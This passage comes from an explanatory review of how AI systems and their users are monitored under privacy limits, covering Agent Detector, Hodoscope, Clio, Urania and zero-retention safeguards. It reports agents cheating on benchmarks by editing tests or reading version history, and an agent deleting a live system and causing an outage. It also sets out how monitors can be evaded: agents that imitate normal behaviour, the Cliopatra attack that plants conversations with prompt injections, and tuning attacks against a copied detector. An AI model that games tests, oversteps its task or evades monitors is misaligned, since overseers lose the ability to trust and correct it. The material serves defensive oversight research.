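All three test agents follow a fairly fixed workflow. A general-purpose assistant chooses the order of its steps, so TraceAegis would flag many legitimate sequences because they are new.

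### Finding agents that nobody approved

TraceAegis only works if the organisation controls the gateway. But employees also run agents that their IT department doesn't know about, from commercial coding assistants to their own short scripts. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) presents Agent Detector, an open-source program that looks for such agents on company Windows computers. Every hour it reads the list of running programs, their network connections, recently looked-up domain names, installed software and certain settings.

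It never reads prompts, conversations or file contents. If it finds a setting that holds an API key (a password for an online service), it records the setting's name but not the key.

Agent Detector relies on hand-written rules and a catalogue with 39 tools and 184 entries for the addresses of AI services, rather than learning from normal behaviour. Its main rule flags a program that is connected to a known AI service and has started a command shell, which lets it act on the computer.

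Canale and Soulis explain why the rule needs the catalogue. Let β(p) be the behaviour of a program p, such as the processes it starts and the timing of its connections, but not the names of its software or of the services it contacts. Suppose an agent and an ordinary script are what they call behavioural twins: they have the same β, but the agent contacts a language model and the script contacts a library of software packages. Any detector that uses only β must give both the same result, so it either misses the agent or flags the script. A detector trained on normal behaviour would have the same problem if it used only β. Canale and Soulis concede that richer measurements, such as the rhythm in which a model streams its answer, might separate real agents from real scripts.

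To test this, they wrote 12 artificial agents and 9 harmless workloads, three of which behaved like the agents. They compared Agent Detector with a list of product names and two behavioural rules. The first rule flags a script interpreter, such as Python, that has an encrypted web connection and has started a shell. The second applies the same test to any program. In the table, a program counts as flagged if the detector caught it in at least three of five runs.

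| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Product signatures | 0 | 0 |
| Behavioural rule, interpreters only | 9 | 4 |
| Behavioural rule, any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and an ordinary software installation. The signatures inevitably scored zero on the artificial agents, because these had no product name, but detected the real AI tools on the same computer.

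Canale and Soulis warn that the perfect score overstates their detector's performance. It found two of the agents in only three of the five runs, and they had corrected two of its rules after seeing its mistakes on this same test. They ran everything on one computer and consider the test too small to rank the detectors. Zero false alerts on the nine harmless workloads would be compatible with a true false-alert rate of about a third, even if those workloads were a random sample of office computing.

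The scans also took place seconds after each agent started, whereas in normal use they are an hour apart. When Canale and Soulis ran 40 scans at random moments on an agent that connected only intermittently, they detected it in 15. Many AI services share network addresses with unrelated websites, and Agent Detector can recognise a connection to such a service only while Windows stores the domain name it looked up, which is five minutes at most. Agent Detector missed a script that ran for five seconds, an agent inside a virtual machine, and an agent that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary.

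Agent Detector's findings still reveal information about the employee. Each finding identifies a tool and a user, and Canale and Soulis acknowledge that hourly findings add up to a timeline of when someone works with an agent. They treat how long records are kept and who may search them as part of the design. The program also shows the employee a notice listing what it found. The monitoring therefore isn't secret, but the notice doesn't reduce what the employer learns.

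Someone may still be able to infer content that has been left out. Canale and Soulis cite an attack on encrypted chatbot traffic in which the attacker worked out the topic of 53% of responses from the lengths of the pieces each response arrived in. They rejected this kind of traffic analysis for their own detector, partly because it comes too close to reading the conversation.

### Choosing which actions people read

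*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool of the same name, meant to reduce how much people have to read when they review what agents did. The tool compares groups, such as several models taking the same test, and puts the actions most distinctive of one group at the top of a reading list. It raises no alerts and has no model of normal behaviour.

A language model first reduces each action to two lines, one for what the agent did and one for why, leaving out the names of files and projects. Another model turns each summary into 3,072 numbers, and a standard method called t-SNE arranges the summaries on a flat map, with similar actions close together. For group g, Hodoscope then computes at each point p:

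Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (1/(K − 1)) Σ f_h(p), summed over every other group h

Here f_g(p) is the density of group g's actions around p, and K is the number of groups. A large positive value means that group g takes actions near p that the other groups rarely take.

Reading ten nearly identical actions would waste a reviewer's time, so the ranking also favours variety. The next action on the list is the one with the highest score:

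score(i) = w(Δ_g(xᵢ)) · min ||xᵢ − xⱼ||, over the actions j already on the list

The weight w runs from 0 to 1 and increases with the density difference. An action with weight 1 at a distance of 0.2 from one already on the list scores 0.2. An action with weight 0.5 at a distance of 3 scores 1.5, so it comes first.

Zhong and colleagues counted how many actions a reviewer would read up to and including the first confirmed problem. In all three tests, the problem was that the agent cheated, either by editing the tests that check its code or by looking up the answer in the project's version history. The last two columns are averages over ten runs.

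| Test | Actions in the group | Confirmed problems | Actions read, Hodoscope | Actions read, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 940 | 17.3% | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 26,375 | 1.1% | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 4,006 | 3.3% | 3 | 29 |

The Commit0 problem was a new discovery. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the version history, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

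This greatly reduces how much a reviewer has to read, but the counts apply only if the reviewer is already looking at the right group. The Commit0 comparison covered 15 models, so a reviewer who started with the top action from each might read 15 actions. Reviewers also normally continue past the first problem. Among the top 20 actions, an average of 5.6 were confirmed problems on Commit0, but only 1.2 on ImpossibleBench and 1.3 on SWE-bench. Most of the actions a reviewer reads may therefore still be innocent, though Zhong and colleagues' strict definitions would miss some cheating.

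Better ranking means people read fewer actions, but it hides nothing in the ones they do read. A reviewer can click on any point of the map to open the original text. An operator could show only the two-line summary at first, much as a guard might watch avatars before opening the real footage. But a language model still has to read every action to write the summaries. In the SWE-bench comparison, it read 11,855 actions of about 11,000 characters each. By default, Hodoscope uses commercial models from OpenAI and Google.

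The test data came from public benchmarks, so no customer lost any privacy. On a live service, comparing customers would highlight whatever is peculiar to each customer's work, while comparing two versions of a model would highlight what changed in the model. Hodoscope can miss misbehaviour that is equally common in every group or that happens only once.

### Can an agent simply look normal?

For *Signals in the Noise* (2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 experts, in fields such as AI security and open-source intelligence, about detecting AI systems that have escaped human control. They argue for watching what a system does instead of searching for traces of known attacks, and describe anomaly detection as the "practical synthesis" of the behavioural signs they examined. An agent that works inside an organisation already has authorised access, so it can do harm without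 malicious code or a break-in that would match a list of known attacks. One interviewee said that agents increasingly write custom infrastructure for each job, which leaves no shared signature.

Their best example is a December 2025 incident at Amazon Web Services. A coding agent with a routine task decided to delete and rebuild a live system, which caused a 13-hour outage without triggering standard security alarms. The deletion would very likely have stood out against a profile of the agent's usual tool calls. But a monitor would have had to block the call to prevent the outage, and TraceAegis examines traces after the fact.

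The agent in that incident wasn't trying to hide. Bollinger and colleagues warn that a capable agent "needs only to look normal". It could work at a human pace, use only administrator-approved tools, and make its traffic resemble an engineer's. They therefore give little weight to round-the-clock activity and more to outputs that go far beyond what the task required.

An agent that imitates the sequences in TraceAegis's profile, though, could do only the harm those sequences allow. The clinic agent might make a wrong referral or produce a misleading checklist, but a coding agent that runs arbitrary commands every day could do almost any kind of harm. Anomaly detection therefore seems a much better safeguard for agents with narrow jobs.

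A security engineer in the same study raised a more basic doubt, saying of years of attempts to flag unusual server and browser behaviour automatically that "we never really succeeded at that". Hand-written signatures for known threats worked better, the engineer said. This is one person's recollection, without figures, and people use servers and browsers in far more varied ways than a clinic agent uses its tools. But it fits Canale and Soulis's finding that knowing which service a program contacted distinguished agents from their twins when behaviour could not.

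Signatures are also better for privacy, because a match identifies what the monitor found, such as a particular product, while an anomaly alert does not. The overseer therefore has less need to open the underlying records. However, somebody has to know about a threat before writing a signature for it, and then keep the list current. Canale and Soulis found that an earlier version of their own catalogue lacked one of Anthropic's address ranges.

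People can use the two methods in sequence, first discovering a problem through anomalies and then writing a signature for it. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent looking up the answer in a project's version history, the model labelled this "a routine investigation step". After they described the trick, it identified the problem immediately.

Specific examples can also make a monitor worse. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating that they had found with Hodoscope to the instructions of several language models that check for cheating. At a false positive rate of 5%, GPT-4.1's detection rate rose from 36% to 44%, but the stronger GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 86% to 58%, perhaps because it looked for the patterns in the examples and missed others.

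## Chat assistants: overseers who see only groups of conversations

Hodoscope helps reviewers choose which of an agent's actions to read. Clio, which Anthropic introduced in December 2024, lets analysts study how people use the chat assistant Claude without reading any conversations. It groups similar conversations and shows the analyst a description of each group. Like Hodoscope, Clio has no model of normal behaviour, so it isn't a normal-only detector. But Anthropic has used it on millions of real conversations, for research and to find misuse, which makes it a good test of whether people can oversee an AI system without seeing what individual users wrote.

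### How Clio groups conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which language models do nearly all the reading. A small Claude model first extracts attributes of each conversation, called facets, such as its language or what the user asked for. The model summarises the request in at most two sentences and is instructed to omit names, places and all other proper nouns. Another network turns each summary into an embedding of 768 numbers. The k-means algorithm then sorts the embeddings into k groups, placing each in the group whose average is nearest.

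A larger Claude model writes a title and a two-sentence description for each group. To capture what sets the group apart, it works from 50 randomly chosen summaries in the group and 50 similar ones from outside it. Claude also arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad categories to thousands of narrow ones. Analysts explore the hierarchy on a map or a tree. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

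Clio has four layers of privacy protection. The first two are instructions to the models that write the summaries and the group descriptions to leave out private information. Third, Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Fourth, a model rates each description from 1 (could identify an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). Clio removes groups that score below 3, the score for details that fit a few thousand people. Tamkin and colleagues thought differential privacy would be difficult to apply to such rich text, so they relied on overlapping safeguards and tests instead of a mathematical guarantee.

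### Tests of accuracy and privacy

To measure accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, against 5% for random guessing, and accuracy was above 92% in every language. Accuracy fell to 84% on a second set about harmful subjects such as making illegal drugs, the kind of conversation that matters most to a safety team. They attribute the drop partly to overlapping topics and partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which also made the artificial conversations worse.

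Staff also read 200 real conversations, half of which Anthropic's safety software had flagged, and judged 96% of Clio's summaries of them accurate. Most errors came from long conversations on several topics. So validating a system that spares people from reading conversations still required reading some, though 200 is very few compared with the million in Clio's main study.

In the privacy test, the automated auditor checked each stage of an analysis of 5,000 conversations. It found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. In a separate check on 1,237 examples, the auditor was right 98% of the time.

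These results are encouraging, but the test probably covered few descriptions. If groups averaged 100 conversations, the figure Tamkin and colleagues use to estimate costs, there were only about 50 descriptions. Finding no leaks in 50 descriptions is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 6%. The test also covered only accidental leaks, since nobody was trying to cause one.

### Why a lone anomaly disappears

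A minimum group size protects individuals by suppressing rare cases, including lone anomalies. Suppose Clio analyses 10,000 conversations with a minimum group size of 50. Among them are 120 requests for help with chemistry homework and one request for help with poisoning a reservoir.

K-means puts every conversation in a group. If the poisoner's conversation is the only one in its group, Clio discards the group. More likely, K-means groups it with 120 conversations about chemistry homework. The model that describes the group is given only 50 of the 121 summaries, so there is a 59% chance that the one about the reservoir is left out. Even if it is included, the model is instructed to write a title that reflects most of the group rather than one or two members. Either way, the overseer sees a group about chemistry homework. If 200 accounts had made the same request, their conversations would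 probably have formed their own group, and the overseer would have seen it.

A detector trained only on normal behaviour has roughly the opposite strengths. It might well flag the single request about the reservoir, but it would probably miss 200 accounts that each asked for something ordinary as part of a coordinated scheme.

A higher minimum protects more people but also hides larger groups of wrongdoers. Anthropic keeps its values of k secret because they could reveal how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

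### Finding misuse without the privacy layers

When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it turns off the minimum group sizes and the automated audit, two of the four protections that apply to research. It can also link the results to individual accounts, but only a small number of authorised staff can see them.

Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but an investigation showed the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them. In another case, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. In a third, several accounts were reselling access to Claude. In some of these schemes, the wording varied enough to evade simple text matching, but Clio groups conversations by meaning.

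In each case, authorised staff investigated by reading conversations, and Clio narrowed down which ones they needed to read. Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic takes no automatic action based on a group alone. This is sensible, because about 3% of the conversations in a typical group don't clearly belong there.

Turning off the minimum sizes would not have exposed the poisoner in the invented example, whose request would still be one of 121 in a group about homework. Clio can also have Claude rate how concerning each conversation is from 1 to 5, and an overseer could sort by that rating to look for lone cases. But Clio would then work as an ordinary classifier, and each alert would lead to one person's conversation.

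The ratings have helped check the classifiers Anthropic already runs. In a sample of 500,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers flagged, and found a correlation of 0.71. Groups where the two disagreed pointed to likely errors, although the comparison treats Claude's ratings as correct.

The classifiers often flagged requests for help with a CV, perhaps because the personal details made them look like attempts to track somebody. They also flagged harmless programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. But they often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of a group of role-play conversations on sensitive themes. The false positives on CVs are especially intrusive, because few documents identify a user as clearly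 as a CV.

### Cliopatra: an attack on the groups

*Cliopatra* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, March 2026) presents the first attack on systems of this kind. The attacker wants to learn which disease a particular person discussed with a chat assistant. The attacker knows the person's age, gender and at least one symptom, and has a list of 47 possible diseases. The attacker also knows which models Clio uses and roughly how large a group must be, can read the published group descriptions, and can open accounts and hold conversations that Clio will later analyse.

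The attack plants conversations that resemble the target's, so that both fall into the same group. The group can then reach the minimum size even though it contains only one real person. The planted conversations also contain prompt injections, which lead the models to disclose what they should leave out.

Annamalai and colleagues tested the attack on their own copy of Clio, not on Anthropic's live system. The targets were 100 conversations that Claude wrote from artificial patient records, placed among 1,000 real ones from WildChat. An attacker who ignored Clio and guessed from the person's age, gender and one symptom was right 22% of the time. The table shows how much Clio's output helped the attacker for each family of models used to run Clio. The last two columns are for a cautious version of the attack, which answers only when a group description appears to reveal the disease.

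| Models running Clio | Diseases identified, always guessing | Targets for which the cautious attack gave an answer | Cautious answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 81% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| Llama | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 39% | 17% | 100% |

The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from Qwen models, which Clio's instructions weren't designed for. The 39% for Claude is more relevant, but it includes lucky guesses. The 17% is probably the best measure of what Clio itself leaked. The attacker could be confident of the diagnosis for those 17 people, whereas guessing would have been right for only four of them.

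Every layer of protection failed in at least some cases. The Claude model was instructed to omit identifying details, but its summaries mentioned the disease in 49% of the target conversations and the person's gender in 53%. The minimum group size failed because it counts accounts regardless of who controls them. The model that describes groups followed the planted instructions.

The automated audit did worst. Annamalai and colleagues ran another test in which the attacker knew five symptoms, and gave the auditor 163 descriptions from which the attack had correctly extracted a disease. The auditor flagged none of them and gave more than half of them the best possible privacy score, on the grounds that they contained no names and that age and gender are common details. A stronger auditing model did no better.

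The attack became much less effective as Clio analysed more conversations. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the cautious version of the attack gave an answer for 26% of targets when Clio analysed 1,000 conversations, 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000. In the largest test it gave two answers, both correct. Annamalai and colleagues argue that a privacy claim should hold for everybody, so even two exposed patients count as a serious breach. That is a fair standard for a system described as privacy-preserving, but the risk to a typical user in a run of a million conversations is probably very small.

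They also adapted the attack to steal API keys from requests for programming help, and it succeeded in 56 of 100 cases. This result is less informative about ordinary users because each artificial request told the assistant to reproduce the key exactly.

### Replies to the attack

Annamalai and colleagues reported the weakness to Anthropic before publication. They say Anthropic replied promptly, questioned how feasible the attack would be, and acknowledged the general risk. It was considering better filters for sensitive content and tighter restrictions on who could use Clio. The researchers doubt that filters will be enough, because a disguised version of their attack still revealed diseases while keeping most personal details out of the group descriptions.

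Damien Desfontaines, a privacy consultant who blogs as Ted, takes a middle position in *Research highlight*. He points out that specialists have known for decades that minimum group sizes fail against people who can insert their own records, and that Anthropic's original analysis missed this possibility. But he also stresses that the attack took place in laboratory conditions, and suggests that Clio may not need differential privacy in practice because Anthropic wasn't sharing the data publicly and analysed only a sample of conversations. He objects that the privacy analysis presented the design as safe in itself instead of relying on these facts.

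This seems the right way to judge the evidence, but one of his reasons has weakened since August 2026, when Anthropic published group descriptions from three studies by outside researchers.

### Urania: a guarantee, and what it costs

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) is a version of Clio with differential privacy. Like Clio, it turns summaries into embeddings and groups them, but it adds noise when it calculates the centres of the groups. It then adds noise to the size of each group and skips those whose noisy size is too small.

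Urania differs most in how it describes a group. For each sampled conversation, a language model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords in each group, adds noise to the counts and keeps the keywords with the highest noisy counts. Another model writes the description from only these keywords, without seeing any conversation or summary. A planted conversation that misleads the model picking keywords can still change each count by at most one, so the privacy guarantee does not depend on a model following instructions.

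Liu and colleagues at Google Research tested Urania on a public collection of chats. They measured how many of the topics found by a simplified copy of Clio also appeared in Urania's descriptions, and asked a language model which system described sample conversations better. The ε in the table is the total for all steps, including choosing the keyword list.

| Total ε | Share of topics covered | Comparisons in which the judge preferred Urania |
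|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.907 | not reported |
| 17 | 0.723 | 62% |
| 14 | 0.461 | 65% |
| 8 | 0.271 | 69% |
| 5 | 0.078 | 64% |

At ε = 5, including one conversation can still make an output about 150 times more likely, yet Urania misses more than 90% of topics. The number of groups falls from about 3,700 at ε = 17 to 300 at ε = 5. Liu and colleagues suspect that the noisy grouping systematically leaves out certain kinds of conversation, but they could not tell which. Small topics seem most likely to be lost, including unusual misuse. A single anomalous conversation cannot reliably appear in the output, for the same reason that a differentially private detector cannot reliably report a single outlier in a security log.

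The judge's preference for Urania is weak evidence that the descriptions are good. When a language model scored each system separately on a scale from 1 to 5, both averaged below 1.4.

The guarantee covers one conversation at a time, so it is weaker for people who have many conversations, just as DPOAD's guarantee was weaker for employees who appeared in several rounds. It also does not protect the stored conversations from the company itself.

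Even a weak guarantee appears to help against planted conversations. Annamalai and colleagues attacked a version of Urania whose keywords were the list of diseases, which favours the attacker. With Claude models, the cautious attack's answers were correct 100% of the time against Clio, but 65% against Urania at ε = 50 and 48% at ε = 25. With Qwen models, they were still always correct at ε = 50. The formal guarantee is meaningless at these levels, so the improvement with Claude models comes from the noise itself, which sometimes puts an unrelated disease in the description.

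Google has begun to use Urania. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?* (2026) applies it to the text prompts that people write for image generators. The paper goes too far in claiming that the descriptions will not contain sensitive data even if the keywords do, since a sensitive keyword that many people share could appear. Researchers are also looking for methods that lose less detail, and *SHIP* (2026) compares its approach with several that offer strict differential privacy, including Urania.

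### Outside researchers who receive only groups

In all the uses of Clio (now called Anthropic Insights) described so far, the overseers worked for the company they were overseeing. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) reports a pilot that let outsiders ask the questions. The participants were a Stanford laboratory that studies social aspects of language technology, an Oxford laboratory that studies human information processing, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models.

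The researchers wrote questions, such as what kind of guidance a person was seeking, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations per study. The researchers received only group descriptions, categories and counts. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, confidentiality, accuracy and information that would help people misuse Claude, but it had no other say over the findings. The Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks, such as legal or financial ones. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves.

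The main difficulty was that nobody could check the answers against the conversations. A badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and Anthropic says such errors are hard to catch without reading the originals. The researchers tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read everything, but some questions that worked there failed on Claude's users, who do less casual and creative writing. Anthropic withheld the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording had produced misleading descriptions.

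The problem is worst for questions about harm. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question asks for a fault in every conversation, Claude will find one. Clearly harmful groups are also "slightly preferred" in the instructions for naming groups, so legal guidance may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic advises researchers not to use the groups to measure how common a harm is. An overseer who sees only groups can learn that some kind of misuse probably exists, but needs another method to find out how much there is.

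Anthropic's staff also reviewed every group before sharing it, and altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study. They shared most descriptions of misuse with the researchers but withheld those that explained how users had got around safeguards. Anthropic's safety team receives data on the misuse these studies uncover. Clio's analyses exclude organisations with zero data retention agreements.

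A team at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results. It identified nobody, though it linked one group to a popular open-source project whose distinctive wording had survived in the description. Anthropic had given the team the finished results, so the team could not test an attack in which someone plants conversations beforehand.

Anthropic considers that attack possible but impractical. It publishes the dates of a sample only after a study, so an outsider would not know when to plant conversations or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to survive random sampling and human review. Annamalai and colleagues object that the researchers, or people they know, could have inside knowledge of a study's design. Anthropic's analysis covers a malicious researcher who tampers with the questions, but not one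 who also plants conversations.

Random sampling is probably the strongest defence here. Suppose a study included one conversation in 400. A particular conversation that an attacker wanted to expose would have a 0.25% chance of being included, however many others the attacker planted. The protection is weaker if the target has many similar conversations, or if the attacker is willing to expose anyone.

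Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially in future studies. This would make it harder both to recognise a particular tool from a description and to plant conversations. But outside researchers would learn nothing about misuse confined to fewer people than the new minimum.

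## Zero data retention: alerts without access to customer content

Clio can only group stored conversations, and it excludes organisations with zero data retention agreements. Under these agreements, an AI provider keeps no prompts or responses after processing a request. Banks, hospitals and law firms often want these terms because they have promised confidentiality to clients and patients. In 2026, however, Anthropic and OpenAI both concluded that checking requests one at a time would miss some of the most serious misuse of their newest models.

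### Misuse spread over many requests

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either question could come from a system administrator, but together they may point to a planned attack. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work.

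The office detector from the first section shows how a pattern can be visible only when days are added together. Its residual score is (x₁ − x₂)²/2, where x₁ and x₂ are the numbers of logins and file accesses minus their averages. Days at (2,−1) and (1,−2) each score 4.5, below the threshold of 6.6 that 1% of normal days exceed. Their total is (3,−3), which scores 18. Ordinary variation also adds up, so the threshold for a two-day total is higher. If the days are independent, it is 13.3, still well below 18.

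This detector has to store only two numbers from the first day. Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), points out that no system can detect behaviour over time without storing something. The companies therefore have to decide how much to store and who should hold it. Running totals are enough for counts, but in Houze's example the first question becomes suspicious only after the second. Probably the best argument for keeping the text is that a summary written before the second question arrived might have dropped the detail that connects them.

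### Anthropic's thirty-day rule

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has by default kept all customer inputs to its most capable models, and the models' outputs, for 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six such models as of November, three versions each of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. The rule also applies to customers who reach the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The previous terms still apply to older models.

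Anthropic argues that its software can detect espionage and extortion campaigns only by comparing many requests. It expected to lose business over the rule, which it said in a risk report quoted by Axios would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" but was essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. Some customers did refuse to accept it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which is unrelated to the Alignment Research Center, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its secret test questions, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, a newsletter article from before either company's new scheme was available.

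By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after the safety software flags it. A log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless the software has flagged it or the law requires keeping it. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may keep a flagged session for up to two years, even if the customer has a zero data retention agreement. A false positive can therefore expose an innocent conversation to a reviewer and keep it about 24 times as long as an unflagged one.

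### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) for customers who cannot accept these terms. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the company consulted more than 100 customers, including the security chiefs of large American banks. Many of them already monitored their own staff and accepted the need to monitor AI agents, but objected to an outsider holding and reading their records.

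EFS keeps the monitoring data in the customer's cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys and access rules. Automated systems analyse a moving window of recent traffic for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen passwords or keys. Flags go directly to the customer, whose staff investigate, so no one at Anthropic needs to read the content. The storage, the keys and the fully automated review are separate options. Anthropic charges nothing for them, though the customer pays its cloud provider for storage and data transfer.

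Anthropic promised to introduce EFS in phases from the autumn. By late November it had opened a beta version to business customers, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). In the meantime, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for internal applications. Anthropic's software still checks each request as it arrives, and the company may withdraw this temporary arrangement.

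### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed its answer, Private Safety Processing, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* on 19 August 2026. The system looks for patterns across related interactions while keeping their content from OpenAI's staff. It is meant to catch attacks like the one Houze described, as well as AI agents that carry on after a user has told them to stop.

The content can stay on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that stores it on OpenAI's infrastructure, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have. In either case, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who disagrees can investigate using its own records and share some of them in an appeal.

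The rule against human review has one exception. American law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible cases, and people review them even under zero data retention. Reviewers will presumably see some innocent images that the software flagged.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's schemes now look much alike. Both leave the records with the customer and rely on software to search them. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* presents the two companies as reaching opposite answers, which was fair when it appeared in August, but news of Anthropic's plan for EFS leaked the next day.

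### What the rollout disclosed

OpenAI promised to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. The phased rollout to API customers, who connect OpenAI's models to their own software, began on 22 September, according to the consultancy Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. OpenAI's developer documentation now cites the white paper and refers readers to its Appendix A for a provision that allows OpenAI to withdraw zero data retention for particular models from particular customers, after notifying them in writing. OpenAI then keeps those customers' content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and excludes the logs from human review unless the law requires it.

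Convective also summarises OpenAI's implementation guide. If a safety classifier refers an interaction, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's storage. They expire after 30 days, and the customer must not delete them earlier. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the stored record, but no copy. If the customer manages its own keys, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt the record.

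"Zero data retention" in this scheme therefore means that the customer keeps the records. This protects them from a curious employee or a thief at OpenAI, but the customer must protect up to 30 days of its AI conversations, all held in one place. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* adds that neither company has said whether a court could obtain such records in a lawsuit against the AI company.

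Storing only some interactions may also weaken detection. Neither question in Houze's example looks harmful, so the classifier might not refer either one. If the sampling rule kept one interaction in ten, the system would store both questions only 1% of the time. An attacker who made hundreds of attempts would leave many more stored interactions. The scheme probably works better against repeated attempts than against a few carefully separated questions, unless the index holds enough information to connect them.

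### What the detectors learn from

Neither company's announcement specifies whether its detectors learn from normal use, known misuse or both, so this can only be inferred from a few phrases. Anthropic mentions detecting "abnormal behavior" when someone has stolen a customer's credentials, which suggests a comparison with the account's normal use. Its other targets, such as cyber and biological weapons, are known harms that a supervised classifier could learn from examples. OpenAI's categories of activity also suggest known harms, since a detector trained only on normal behaviour cannot categorise what it flags.

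Training a detector only on normal behaviour would be difficult here because the provider would need examples of each customer's ordinary work, which the customer has refused to hand over. The provider could instead fit the detector inside the customer's storage, but under OpenAI's scheme the classifier selects some of the stored records because they look suspicious, so the stored records would give a distorted picture of normal use. Suppose the classifier refers 1% of interactions and the sampling rule keeps another 1% at random. About half the stored records would then be suspicious, and a subspace fitted to all of them could treat the suspicious records' peculiarities as normal, much as the network detectors did with an outage. The provider would have to fit the detector to the random sample alone.

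*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* raises the more basic objection that employees may be unable to see the data, but the company's software still has to read it somehow. Neither company had explained how when the article appeared. The descriptions of EFS also leave unclear who runs the software. One Anthropic researcher described it as systems "we provide to you", while a bank quoted in Anthropic's announcement says that Anthropic "operates the detection". The simplest possibility is that the provider's ordinary servers receive temporary permission to decrypt the records, in which case the customer relies mainly on the provider's access controls. Stronger arrangements are possible, and they differ in whom the customer and the provider have to trust.

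### Letting the customer run the detector

The provider can send its detector to the customer, who runs it on the stored records and returns only the alerts. Similarly, each machine in Kurt and colleagues' network detector scores its own traffic. The customer can monitor what the software sends out to check for itself whether any content leaves.

But the provider has to trust the customer to run the software unaltered on complete records, and also gives away the detector. Someone with a copy of a subspace detector knows the mean μ and the normal directions P, and can calculate which changes would bring a score down to zero. Even without understanding the mathematics, they could rehearse an attack and adjust it until the detector stopped flagging it. If the provider fitted the detector to other customers' data, the parameters may also reveal something about those customers.

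### Protected hardware

Confidential computing uses a processor that encrypts a program's memory so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. In a step called remote attestation, the processor first computes a fingerprint of the loaded program and signs the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer built in. The customer's key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved detector. If they match, the server releases the decryption key, and the protected program reads the records, scores them and sends out an alert.

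This hides the detector from the customer and the records from the provider, at close to normal speed. The operator can still observe when the program runs, how long it takes and how much data it fetches. Researchers have used such traces to extract secrets from some earlier processors. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that users still have to trust the chip manufacturer, the companies that run the network and the abuse-monitoring system.

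Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it is harmless. A detector that copied part of a prompt into its alert would pass the check if its fingerprint were on the approved list. Restricting each alert to a category and a severity greatly limits what it can leak. With 20 categories and five severities, an alert has only 100 possible values, or less than 7 bits of information, so leaking 1,000 characters would take more than 1,000 alerts. Somebody independent still has to inspect the program, and do so again whenever an update changes the fingerprint. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, the abstract of a talk by Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, lists software updates and appeals among the difficulties with such designs.

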